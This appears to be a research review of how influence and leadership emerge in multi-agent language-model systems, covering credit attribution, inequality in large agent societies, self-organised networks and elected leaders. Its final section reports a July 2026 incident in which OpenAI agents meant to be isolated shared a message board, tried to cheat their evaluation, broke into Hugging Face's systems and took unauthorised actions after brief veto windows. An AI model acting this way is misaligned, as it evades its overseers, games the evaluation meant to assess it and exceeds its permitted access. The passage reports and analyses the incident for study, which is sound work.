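| Method | Model calls per question | Rank correlation with exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 95.9 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 54.8 | 0.575 |
| Asking a model to divide the credit | 13.7 | 0.479 |
| Tracing support through one run | 13.7 | 0.814 |

With four agents, tracing needed 13.8 calls instead of 207, but its correlation with the exact values fell to 0.665. It sometimes missed an agent whose statement would also have been enough. The main comparison excludes criteria that the grading model graded inconsistently, so results could be worse in ordinary use.

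The researchers then tested whether the agents with high contributions could also do the most damage. They made one agent at a time produce false information in four kinds of workflow, each with five agents. The damage closely tracked the agents' contributions, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 for medium and strong errors. The workflows' design helped produce this high correlation, because the last agent only passed the result on and the others had clearly separate jobs.

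In workflows without these restrictions, an agent could contribute little and still have power over the output. One team had several specialists and a final agent, F, that merged and formatted their work. F added few new ideas, so its contribution was low, but the team's score fell sharply when the researchers gave F disruptive instructions. F clearly had the power to change the output. One could check whether it used that power in ordinary runs by comparing the specialists' conclusions with the text F produced from them.

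## Unequal participation in societies of 8 to 512 agents

Removing each agent in turn and rerunning the team soon becomes impractical as the team grows, so researchers usually count how much of the work each agent did in large groups. Venkatesh and Cui (2026) did this for groups of 8 to 512 agents in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* They conclude that a minority of agents comes to do a disproportionate share of the reasoning, even though all the agents start out the same, and that this inequality grows with group size.

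### From a log to a graph of claims

All agents in a group ran the same model with the same basic instructions. The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Venkatesh and Cui tested seven group sizes and seven communication topologies, including a chain, a star, a fully connected network and a network in which agents consulted peers with good reputations. They drew roughly 400 tasks from four benchmarks covering multi-step questions, software repair, planning and cooperation. They ran every combination five times, for a total of about 98,000 runs.

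The logs record claims, which are pieces of reasoning such as a proposed solution, a correction or an objection. After an agent proposes a first claim, four kinds of event can follow:

- Delegate: an agent creates a subtask, in which new claims can start.
- Revise: an agent writes a new version of one earlier claim.
- Contradict: an agent disputes an earlier claim, so the reasoning branches.
- Merge: an agent combines several earlier claims into one.

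Linking each claim to the earlier ones it builds on produces a graph. A cascade is an original claim and everything that descends from it. Suppose claim 2 revises claim 1, claim 3 contradicts claim 1, claim 4 revises claim 2, and claim 5 merges claims 2, 3 and 4 into an answer. These five claims form one cascade of size 5.

The runs produced more than 1.5 million cascades, revision chains, contradiction bursts, and merges. The exact total is uncertain because one table lists 411,300 complete cascades and another lists about 170,000.

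### How unequal the groups were

Venkatesh and Cui report that in large groups, the busiest 10% of active agents did up to 34% of the work, compared with 10% if all active agents did the same amount. The paper's appendix gives somewhat lower figures.

| Agents in group | Share of busiest 10% | Gini | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 0.20 | 7 |
| 32 | 21% | 0.25 | 26 |
| 128 | 23% | 0.31 | 93 |
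| 512 | 29% | 0.39 | 328 |

Inequality rises steadily with group size, but a group of 512 still has 328 effective agents, so no small clique did most of the work. It is unclear why the top 10%'s share is higher when only active agents are counted. Leaving out inactive agents makes the top 10% a smaller group, which should lower its share.

Inequality varied widely with the network's topology. With GPT-4o-mini, the busiest 10% of agents did 17% of the work in chains, 21% in hierarchies, and 32% in both stars and fully connected networks. A star has a hub, but every agent in a fully connected network has the same position, so position can't explain the inequality there.

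### What chance alone would produce

Chance alone can make identical agents contribute unequally, so an equal share is the wrong baseline for deciding whether a group has an elite. Suppose two identical agents produce four claims, and a fair coin toss decides who writes each one. They split the claims evenly in 6 of the 16 equally likely outcomes. One agent writes three claims in 8 outcomes and all four in 2. The busier agent's average share is (6 × 50% + 8 × 75% + 2 × 100%)/16, or about 69%.

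Criminologists have the same problem. Prieto Curiel (2019), in *Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?*, simulated people who all had the same risk of becoming victims. With an average of one crime per person per year, 37% of them suffered none, just by chance. The rarer the crimes were, the more concentrated they looked, whether he used the Gini coefficient or the share of crimes suffered by the top 10% of victims.

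For a large group of agents in which every claim goes to a random agent, the expected values are:

| Claims per agent (average) | Busiest 10% of all agents | Busiest 10% of active agents | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 21% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 24% | 21% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 18% | 18% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 16% | 16% | 0.18 |
| 20 | 14% | 14% | 0.13 |

If claims were distributed at random, with an average of two per agent, a group of 512 would have a Gini coefficient of 0.39, the same as Venkatesh and Cui report, and about 341 effective agents, close to their 328. In a group of eight, an average of about six random claims per agent would produce their Gini coefficient of 0.20. Chance alone could therefore explain nearly all of the trend in these two measures if agents in larger groups had fewer events each. It can explain only part of the busiest agents' share. Among active agents, the top 10% would have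 a share of at most about 22% by chance, so if the reported 34% is right, chance explains no more than half of the 24-point excess over an equal share.

The appendices don't establish whether the inequality exceeds what chance would produce. They use a random baseline for how often agents return to a claim, but they compare agents' shares only with an equal split. The Gini coefficient varied little between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.018, but this isn't evidence against chance, because luck produces about the same amount of inequality every time in a large group. Testing for chance would require the average number of events per agent, which the appendices don't report.

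Random assignment may not be the right baseline either, since the software might give agents regular turns. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, 28% of the agents were inactive and the busiest 10% did 14% of the work. If all the active agents had done equal amounts, the busiest 10% would have done almost exactly the same share (10/72, or 13.9%). Random assignment would have given them a larger share.

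A better baseline would keep the features of the real system that do not depend on an elite. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) does this for two social networks by keeping each user's number of comments and distributing the comments randomly among communities. For a group of agents, one could keep the number of events and each agent's number of turns, then shuffle the events among the turns.

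*A measure of the concentration of rare events* (Prieto Curiel and Bishop, 2016) proposes an alternative index, which estimates people's underlying rates from their counts and measures inequality between those rates. In Prieto Curiel's simulations of identical people, the index stayed near zero however rare the crimes were.

### Whether agents favour popular claims

Venkatesh and Cui attribute the inequality to what they call reinforced routing. In their model, an agent picks up an existing claim with a probability that depends on *x*, the number of events that already build on it:

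P(claim *i*) = *x*ᵢ^β / Σⱼ *x*ⱼ^β

If β is 0, an agent is equally likely to pick any claim. If β is positive, agents are more likely to pick claims that already have more events, a pattern called preferential attachment. For example, an agent choosing between a claim with 32 events and a claim with 1 would pick the first 97% of the time if β were 1, but only 64% of the time if β were 0.16, the value for GPT-4o-mini.

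| Model | β | Share of busiest 10% | Active agents | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.16 | 25% | 81% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.15 | 23% | 79% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.13 | 19% | 78% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.07 | 14% | 72% | 27% |

Venkatesh and Cui report a correlation of 0.97 between β and the busiest 10%'s share, both across experimental conditions and across models. The correlation across models rests on only four points, one of which is a much smaller model with the lowest value in every column. The explanation is also incomplete, because β describes inequality between claims, not agents. When others revise an agent's popular claim, they do the extra work. That agent's own share rises only if it keeps returning to the claim, which Venkatesh and Cui believe happens in long loops of revision.

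A β this small is also unlikely to account for the largest cascades, one of which had 1,320 events. In *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz solved a model in which each new member of a network links to one earlier member, with the same kind of preference for popular ones. An exponent of 1 produces a power law, in which very well-connected members are rare but not negligible. Above 1, a single member gets nearly all the links. Below 1, very well-connected members are far rarer than under a power law. Claims can have several parents, so the model doesn't fit them exactly. But Venkatesh and Cui mention that large cascades can also arise without any preference for popular claims. If each claim leads to about one more on average, some cascades end at once and others become very large.

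A strong link between past and future activity doesn't prove that popularity causes activity. Suppose agents ignore what other agents did and choose claim A over claim B 80% of the time because A is better. After ten choices, A has about eight events and B has about two, and the next agent is four times as likely to choose A as B. An investigator would calculate a β of 1, although popularity has no effect.

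In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) asked agents running GPT-5.6 Sol which of 114 economics papers they would read in full. When agents couldn't see one another's choices, the Gini coefficient of choices across papers was 0.753. Random choices would have given about 0.13, so the agents' shared preferences produced most of the inequality. Showing agents how many earlier agents had chosen each paper raised the coefficient to 0.844.

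Chupilkin then gave randomly selected papers a head start of five invented selections. Later agents chose these papers 60% of the time, compared with 14.45% for the same papers without a head start. Language models can therefore strongly favour popular items, at least when they see a count. Venkatesh and Cui's agents saw a history of the discussion instead, so the size of the effect may differ for them. One could test this by inserting invented references to randomly chosen claims into the history and checking whether agents build on those claims more often.

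### When branches multiply faster than merges

Delegation and contradiction open new branches, which can branch again, while merging combines them. Venkatesh and Cui found that the ratio of merges to these branching events fell from 0.21 in short cascades in small groups to 0.07 in the largest cascades in groups of 512. They call this an integration bottleneck and argue that it leaves more and more unresolved work with the same few agents.

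Counting merges can exaggerate the problem, because merges differ in size. Combining 20 branches two at a time takes 19 merges, but combining them all at once takes only one. The largest merge in the experiment combined 33 claims. Large merges must have been difficult, however, because each agent had a context window of only 4,000 tokens and could write up to 1,000 tokens at a time, so four claims of the maximum length would have filled the window. These settings may therefore have partly caused the bottleneck, and it might be less severe for models that can read much more at once.

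Groups did best at a moderate level of activity. Of the most intense runs, 68% failed, compared with an overall failure rate of 52% for GPT-4o-mini groups. Hard tasks probably cause both more argument and more failure, so this difference doesn't show that intense activity causes failure.

Venkatesh and Cui's remedy, Deficit-Triggered Integration, forces a merge when branching gets too far ahead. For each cascade, the system calculates

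deficit = *a* × *t*^*b* − *M*

where *t* is the number of events so far, *M* is the number of merges, and the constants *a* and *b* come from earlier runs. If the deficit exceeds a threshold, the system collects the latest claim from each branch, has them combined into one, sends the result to the agents working on that cascade and starts counting again. Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and the threshold is 6. After 64 events, the first term is 8. If there has been one merge, the deficit is 7 and the system forces another. If there have been three, the deficit is 5 and the agents carry on.

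The remedy produced relative gains in success rate ranging from 2.07% for question answering in a chain to 12.34% for planning in densely connected networks. From the average planning success rate of 45%, a 12.34% gain would be about 5.6 percentage points. The busiest agents' share of the work also fell.

Venkatesh and Cui take this as proof that too little merging causes failures. But the remedy also gives agents a fresh summary, which could help by itself when they can read so little at a time. Giving another set of groups the same number of summaries at random times would show whether the timing matters.

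Forced merging could concentrate authority while spreading the work, because the agent that writes the merged claim, like any summariser, controls which information is passed on. A count of events would give the merge no more weight than any of the dozens of other events.

### Generated tasks and older models

The benchmarks didn't contain enough work for 512 agents, so a language model wrote additional tasks related to the original ones. This was meant to make the workload grow with the group, but the number of agents per subtask still rose from about two in the smallest groups to about nine in the largest. Nine agents have more of one another's claims to revise and dispute than two do, so crowding could explain some of the apparent effect of group size. The planning tasks, which had the largest cascades, came from a benchmark that supplied only about 14 original tasks.

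Venkatesh and Cui instructed agents to correct errors in one another's work and to build on useful reasoning instead of repeating it. They describe these instructions as neutral about strategy, but the instructions encourage agents to return to existing claims. In the reputation network, the software chose which peers an agent consulted, so some of the concentration there came from the design.

All four models date from 2024. Groups of the more capable models were more unequal, so today's models might produce still more inequality. But today's models can also do much more of a task alone, which would leave less to delegate or dispute.

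### Writing claims and settling questions

Even a perfect baseline would show only that some agents do more work than others. Suppose that in the earlier example, agent A wrote claims 1, 2 and 4, B wrote the contradiction, and C wrote the merged answer. A wrote 60% of the claims. But if C accepted B's objection and dropped A's solution, C chose the answer despite writing only 20% of the claims.

None of the four kinds of event records whether the group accepted a claim. A contradiction counts as work even if the other agents ignore it. The experiment's settings list a fifth kind of event, endorsement, which would be closer to a decision, but Venkatesh and Cui don't include it among the operations that build the graph.

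Attention is also more concentrated than activity on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.84 for activity on Moltbook, compared with 0.47 on Reddit. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports coefficients of 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for the upvotes they received. Counting posts would therefore greatly understate how unequally the agents distributed their upvotes.

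Agents that attract attention don't necessarily gain lasting influence. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) mapped who commented on whose posts each day on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and ranked the agents with PageRank. The top agents changed from day to day. After an agent commented on a post, its later posts became no more similar to that post than to a random post from the same day. Moltbook's agents had no common task, so they had less reason to follow one another than a team would, but the result shows that agents can interact a great deal and remain almost unchanged.

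Venkatesh and Cui's logs record which earlier claims went into every merge, so they could support a more direct measure than the number of claims each agent wrote. Where the merged claims gave conflicting answers, one could count how often each agent's answer survived. An agent whose answers usually survive might simply be right more often, so the next step would be to replay some merges with its answer replaced by a wrong one.

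## Agents that choose their own partners, roles and leaders

In most of the systems described so far, a designer or a program determined which agents could talk to one another. If agents make that choice themselves, an agent may become central because the others judge it worth hearing from, or because the rules show it to them more often.

### How a network of agents grows

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let networks grow while agents worked on questions whose evidence was split into five pieces. Each agent held one piece, so it had to consult others. The agents answered questions about book passages in one task and debated topics such as whether language-learning apps can make someone fluent in the other.

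Each network had two types of agent, R and B, which differed in their model or their assigned role. It started with two agents of each type and no links, then went through 100 steps. In about half of the steps, a new agent joined and either made offers to existing agents or received offers from them. In the other half, existing agents made offers to one another. (The abstract mentions 100 agents, but these settings produce about 54.) Each step had three offers:

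1. A program picks a sender and a receiver.
2. The sender writes a paragraph to persuade the receiver to work with it.
3. The receiver reads the paragraph and the sender's evidence, then accepts or rejects the offer. If it accepts, it decides how many tokens, extra rounds of conversation and how much reasoning effort to spend on the sender.

The program then rescales the amounts so that every step adds the same total attention to the network.

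The receiver sets the strength of a link, so these links are better evidence of influence than a count of messages sent. But the receiver's instructions also name the model the sender runs on, so GPT-4.1 could get more attention than GPT-4.1 mini either because it writes better paragraphs or because of its name. Swapping the names in the instructions would show which explanation is right.

### The part that the protocol builds in

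The program does not pick senders evenly. It first picks a type, then a random agent of that type. The probability that it picks type R is

π(R) = (*D*(R) + 1.5 × *N*(R)) / (*D* + 1.5 × *N*)

where *D*(R) is the attention that R agents' messages have received so far, *N*(R) is the number of R agents, and *D* and *N* are the totals for the whole network. After 40 steps, a typical network has 24 agents and 120 units of attention. If half the agents are type R and their messages have received 90 units, the next sender will be type R with probability (90 + 18)/(120 + 36), or 69%. A similar rule picks receivers.

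This is preferential attachment by design, at least between types. Zhang and Krishnamurthy justify it by arguing that people and agents see only part of a network, and that showing every agent to every other would be expensive and cause a lot of redundant communication. However, limited visibility doesn't require favouring prominent agents, since the program could show each agent a few candidates picked at random.

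A rough calculation with the experiment's settings shows how much the rule matters. Suppose the two types are equally common and receivers always give an R agent's offer twice as much attention as a B agent's. If the program picked both types equally often, R agents' messages would end up with about 58% of the attention. This is below two thirds because in some steps all three offers come from the same type, which leaves receivers no choice. Under the actual rule, R agents' share settles at about 69%, which more than doubles their lead over an equal split. If receivers had no preference, though, both types would still end up with about half.

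The program also doesn't favour a popular agent over others of the same type. Zhang and Krishnamurthy point out that a few agents nevertheless collected many more links than expected in a standard random network. But agents that join early have more time to collect links, so a fairer comparison would be a network that grows at the same rate with every choice random.

### Why the shares settle down

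Let Θ be the list of type R's shares of the attention given and received so far, and let *F*(Θ) be the shares one would expect in the next step. The shares stop changing when

Θ\* = *F*(Θ\*)

In the example above, if R agents' messages have had 50% of the attention so far, their expected share in the next step is 58%, which raises their overall share. If they have had 90%, their expected share is 79%, which lowers it. In both cases, their overall share approaches 69%. Luck also matters less over time, because each new step is a smaller part of the total.

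Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that the shares converge to a single equilibrium if *F* always brings two different starting points closer together. An early lead then has no effect on which type ends up ahead. They give a formula that confirms this condition when its result is below 1, but the result for their own experiment is at least 1.6. The shares may still converge, as they do in the example, because the formula is stricter than necessary. A version of the model fitted to the agents' decisions predicted the shares in real runs with an average error of 10% to 11%.

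### Stronger models and favoured roles

Zhang and Krishnamurthy measure a type's influence by dividing the attention its messages received by the attention it gave to others' messages.

| Difference between the types | Usually more influential | Usually less influential |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Role, with the same model | Explainer, Proponent, Comprehensive Analyst | Verifier, Opponent, Selective Analyst |
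| Role and model | The same three roles, with a weaker model | The same three roles, with a stronger model |

The stronger model of each pair became central in the first row, but in the last row a weaker model became central because of its role. The paper calls this a glass-ceiling effect, after the barriers that keep qualified people out of top jobs.

The measure divides the attention an agent receives by the attention it gives, so reading other agents' messages lowers its score. Suppose Explainers receive 60 units of attention and give 40, while Verifiers receive 40 and give 60. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.67. But a Verifier has to read other agents' work to check it, and if its objections determine which answers the group accepts, it has more authority than the ratio implies. The ratio also ignores volume. An agent that received 3 units and gave 1 scores higher than an agent that received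 30 and gave 20.

To test the consequences, the researchers froze finished networks and ran five more rounds of communication on 50 questions. Correct answers became more common and false statements rarer when reliable agents were central, and the opposite happened when less reliable agents were. The researchers had chosen which agents introduced the true or false content, so the result mainly shows that central agents spread whatever they start with. All the agents in this test ran Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the result doesn't show what happens when a weaker model is central.

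They also tried weakening the links from the favoured type to the other one. For a link from an R agent to a B agent, the new strength is

*w*(β) = max(*w* − β, 0)

With β at 0.2, a link of strength 0.5 falls to 0.3. (The paper's overview describes β as strengthening the favoured type, but the formula weakens it.) Raising β modestly increased the share of correct answers in networks where less reliable Explainers dominated, and gradually reduced it where the dominant agents were reliable. Answer quality in debates followed the same pattern. Weaker links also make the program pick R agents as senders less often, because it favours the type whose messages have received more attention. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effects of this selection rule from those of the receivers' preferences, but rerunning it with both types shown equally often would.

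### Agents that choose their own roles

Partner choice is only one kind of freedom. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, let agents decide what to do, in groups of 4 to 256. The paper reports more than 25,000 task runs with eight models, although its table of experiments adds up to 20,810. The tasks ranged from a security review to a dispute over resources between a chief executive, lawyers and a finance director. Dochkina tested eight protocols and reports detailed results for four:

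- Coordinator: one agent assigns roles, and the others work in parallel.
- Sequential: agents take turns in a fixed order. Each sees the finished work of those before it, then picks a role or abstains.
- Broadcast: all agents announce the roles they intend to take, then make a final choice.
- Shared: all agents choose at once, knowing only who did what in earlier tasks.

A language model rated the quality of the results from 0.25 to 1.

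| Protocol | 8 agents, GPT-4.1 mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | 0.503 | not reported |

The sequential protocol beat the coordinator by 14% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 12% with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Dochkina concludes that groups do best with a little structure and a free choice of roles. But agents in the sequential protocol can also build on finished work, whereas a coordinator's workers can't see one another's work. Agents in the Shared protocol chose their roles just as freely and did worst, so seeing earlier work may be the more important difference. One could test this by having a coordinator assign the roles and then letting the agents work in turn.

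The fixed order may also give some agents more authority than others. The first agent chooses its role and approach before any other agent has committed to one, and the last can respond to every other agent, but none can respond to it. Dochkina doesn't measure whose contributions determined the final result. Repeating the same tasks with the agents in a shuffled order would show whether an agent's influence depends on its position.

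Roles changed constantly, with eight agents producing 5,006 different role names over the experiment, though this count treats two names for the same job as two roles. In one sequential experiment, 38 of the 60 agents that didn't contribute had abstained voluntarily. When there was a coordinator, it had left out all 60 of the inactive agents. In a separate comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better when it chose its own roles than with fixed ones (0.594 against 0.574), but GLM-5 did worse (0.519 against 0.574).

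The groups' hierarchies were shallow. Dochkina measures depth as the longest chain of agents that depend on one another, and it grew only from 1 to 2 as groups grew from 4 to 64 agents. Authority can still be extremely concentrated in a shallow hierarchy. A group in which one agent directs 63 others has the same depth as a group of 32 separate pairs. In another test, groups of 32 recovered their usual quality within one round after losing their hub agent. This shows that the hub was easy to replace, but it could still have held a lot of authority before it was removed. All 32 agents could also communicate with one another, so the hub had no special position in the network.

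### Elected leaders and a shared resource

A group can also choose a leader by voting. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) simulates groups of agents that live off a shared resource for up to six cycles. In each cycle, four candidates each write a policy, and the other agents vote. The candidate with the most votes becomes leader, with ties broken at random. Every agent then decides privately how much to harvest, and nobody can enforce the leader's policy. Only the leader sees the true figures. It reports on them to the group, sometimes with permission to lie, and opens a discussion.

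The stock left after the harvest multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a limit of 100 units. With eight agents and average growth, each can take 6.25 units from a full stock and it will fully recover, because the remaining 50 units double to 100. If the stock falls below a minimum such as 5 units, the simulation ends.

The candidates had altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive personalities. The researchers compared groups that elected leaders with groups that had one permanent leader and groups that had none. The table shows average results for eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest.

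| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 |
| Permanent, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |

Across all models and settings, elected groups harvested 55.4% more than leaderless ones and survived 128.6% longer. They also harvested 16.7% more than groups with permanent leaders, but that average includes the groups that competitive leaders ruined. In this table, a permanent prosocial leader did better than elections. With 20 agents running GPT-4.1, though, one kind of elected group did better than the best group under a permanent leader (207 against 173). Elections help mainly by letting the group avoid or replace a bad leader.

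Some of the improvement over leaderless groups may come from the members' personalities rather than from leadership. Half the members of an eight-agent elected group are candidates with their own personalities, while a leaderless group has only neutral agents. Running the same mix of personalities with a randomly chosen leader would separate the effect of the election from the effect of the members.

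Voters strongly preferred prosocial and altruistic candidates. However, all the voters ran the same model with the same neutral personality and output randomness set to zero. Their agreement could therefore be one judgement counted several times, as in a panel of copies.

### Being mentioned and being followed

To measure influence, Faulkner and colleagues built a network from the discussions. They added 1 to the link from one agent to another whenever the first mentioned the second by name or nominated it to speak next. They then calculated degree, betweenness and eigenvector centrality for each candidate.

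Election winners were not clearly more central than losing candidates. In groups with one candidate of each personality, prosocial candidates had an average degree of 82.6 and competitive ones 63.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. In groups with more self-interested candidates, individualists had higher eigenvector centrality than prosocial candidates. The researchers conclude that influence was widely spread and that losing candidates still had a say.

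Mentions are a poor sign of influence in this simulation, however, because agents can also name someone to accuse them of taking too much. Agents harvested about 7.8 units each per cycle in leaderless groups, compared with 4.8 under a permanent prosocial leader, calculated by dividing the average total harvest by the average number of cycles and by eight agents. The leader took 4.9, so the seven neutral agents must have averaged about the same. Replacing one neutral agent with a prosocial leader apparently led the others to harvest less, which is better evidence of effective authority than any of the centrality scores.

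The same approach could work for elected leaders. When a random draw settles a tied election, chance decides which policy the group gets. Comparing harvests after such ties would show how much the winner's policy affects them, separately from the group's own inclination to save, which also influences whom it elects.

### Leaders chosen by their scores

Agents can elect a leader based on its promises, or they can choose one based on its results. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026) describes a system in which teams of agents learn from each batch of tasks and can change their own roles and rules. A chair receives each task, calls on the other agents and submits the final answer. In the competitive version of the system, the agent with the highest contribution score becomes chair for the next batch, unless there is a tie for first place.

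In some teams, one specialist, such as the agent that searches the web, had a stronger model than all the other agents, including the first chair. Hwang and colleagues report that successful teams moved the chair to their most capable member, while the other agents stopped contributing unless they removed a bottleneck. The best teams beat a strong agent that had learned alone by up to 25 points. The rule gives the new chair formal authority, and when the other agents stop contributing, the chair also loses input that might have changed its decisions.

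This makes the choice of chair important, but the system checks it less than other changes. When a team revises its roles and rules, the system compares the new version with the old one on 20 separate problems and rejects it if it is clearly worse. A new chair can take over without this test, so a misleading score could put the wrong agent in charge.

### Influence or a good prediction?

Ji and colleagues simulated a village with no elections or appointed leaders, and report that lasting differences in authority emerged anyway. Their measure of authority doesn't support such a strong conclusion. An agent scores highly if its proposals for how others should divide their labour closely match what they then do. But villagers soon settled into stable specialities, so an agent could score highly by proposing what they were already doing. If a villager spent 80% of the last round on one product,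 another agent proposes 80% again, and the villager does the same as before, the proposer gets full credit although nothing changed. Measuring how far the villager moved from its previous division of labour towards the proposal would avoid this.

Ji and colleagues also report that authority went disproportionately to agents with strong social ties within a family. The coefficient for this effect is 0.603 and statistically significant in the main analysis, but 0.070 and not significant in a second analysis with the same model and equally skilled groups. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the family effect is not reliable evidence about how authority forms.

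### When free choice produces a centre

Visible popularity makes concentration more likely. On Moltbook, accounts that joined early received a disproportionate share of attention, which *Let There Be Claws* attributes partly to public upvote counts and lists of trending posts. According to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. But Li and colleagues found that the most prominent agents changed from day to day, so attention can be very unequal even when the agents receiving most of it keep changing.

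Conflict can also make one agent the centre of a discussion. *How Communication Modalities Shape Topology in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* analysed 97 discussions and measured how unequally agents received replies. In groups of like-minded agents, the Gini coefficient was only 0.026. Adding one negative agent raised it to 0.385, and the replies formed a star around one agent. That agent was probably the negative one, in which case the others may have been replying mainly to disagree.

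Other tendencies spread links out. *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024) found that most language models consistently preferred to connect with friends of friends, which builds clusters but not necessarily a single hub. Lasting leaders were rare in the teams that shared a forum without assigned roles. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* reports that teams of ten with a manager did worse than teams without one.

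An agent gains lasting authority only if the others agree on whom to follow and their choice affects who gets the next opportunity. A count of past choices, a rule that shows popular agents more often, or a position such as chair can make an advantage last. Dochkina's agents reinvented their roles for every task, so being important in one task gave them little advantage in the next. In Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks, receivers repeatedly favoured the same type of agent, and the program gave that type more chances to be heard.

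## The leader that emerged among OpenAI's agents in July 2026

Researchers who let agents choose their own partners or leaders still write the rules for meeting, voting and scoring. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents organised themselves without such rules. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but they shared a message board, tried to cheat the evaluation they were taking and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

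Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the events of July 7 to 13. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so differences between models can't explain much about which agent led.

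### The founder and its successor

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. The task was unintentionally impossible, and on the evening of July 8 the agent posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841's reasoning suggests that it didn't realise it had prompted them, and thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

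About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task found the board. METR calls it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI removed part of its name from the published account. The second agent asked for the founder's notes and mentioned that it had a much larger budget, which let it do far more work before its run ended. The founder concluded that this agent "can take over research" and posted the notes as a file.

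PHASEONE[big] quickly began to hand out work. It split its first project with two other agents, telling one of them which parts to take and which parts PHASEONE[big] would do. By about 1 p.m. on July 9, a few hours after it arrived, it had made 31 assignments, and it eventually made hundreds. Agents that accepted assignments often passed parts of the work on to others.

PHASEONE[big] and the founder differed in ways that matter for leadership, although the blogger Policy Tensor (2026), in *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA*, considers them practically identical and asks how a hierarchy could arise among such similar agents. PHASEONE[big] had more budget left, and it started with the founder's findings as well as its own. A large budget wasn't enough to make an agent a coordinator, though. EARLY[big] also had a very large budget, and it agreed to end its run early for an experiment after others urged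 it to.

Such experiments could ruin an agent's run, so the group needed volunteers. PHASEONE[big] often made a long-running agent a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take the risk. One agent promised to take part because it thought it should "obey collective", then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it seems to have given in. The volunteers were acting against their own tasks, which is evidence of real influence. However, some believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they may have felt they had little to lose.

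One series of experiments gives the clearest sign that PHASEONE[big]'s choices changed what the group did. An agent called 49903 proposed the idea on July 9, and several agents tried it that morning. Interest then largely died out until PHASEONE[big] made the project a priority and appointed a series of owners, who recruited new volunteers. Many attempts failed on July 10, but one succeeded early on July 11 with help from several other agents. Somebody else might eventually have revived the project if PHASEONE[big] had not.

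Other assignments achieved little. PHASEONE[big] put one agent in charge of working out why the agents' computers sometimes restarted without warning. That agent made no significant progress, and a different agent built a working monitoring system only after two large waves of restarts. Agents could also put their own tasks first. Agent 49903 planned a risky experiment of its own but cancelled it minutes before finishing, because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit.

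### Owners, holds and vetoes

The agents also coordinated through conventions that any of them could use. An agent could declare itself the owner of a task or a shared file. It could post HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to tell them to proceed, or STOP or VETO to block an action.

In one team, agent B owned a shared file that only it was supposed to change. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to replace the file because that would break the rule. It looked at how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and waited for a veto. None came, so it restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and posted that it was holding its own changes. The convention therefore affected D, which waited although it could have acted at once.

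In another case, an agent announced a riskier action and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it within about 40 seconds. Nobody objected, and it proceeded. The other agents had a formal right to block the action but almost no effective authority over it. If three teammates each look at the board once every ten minutes, at unrelated times, the chance that at least one of them looks during a given 40 seconds is 1 − (1 − 40/600)³, or about 19%, and that agent would still need time to read the proposal and reply.

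When agents did have time, one objection could be enough to stop an action. An agent asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another agent vetoed this, and the first agent obeyed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes this exchange, along with cases that went differently. One agent complained that another had ignored its requests to pause. Another hesitated to do something it recognised as unauthorised, but went ahead after somebody posted GO with a six-minute deadline.

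These examples show that commands sometimes worked and sometimes didn't, but not how often. Calculating a compliance rate would require knowing every HOLD, GO and VETO, which agents read each one in time, and what those agents did next.

Commands were also hard to trust because anyone could post under any name. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action. CDA23, an agent that was an important coordinator that day, then announced that future GO commands would need a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, although at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

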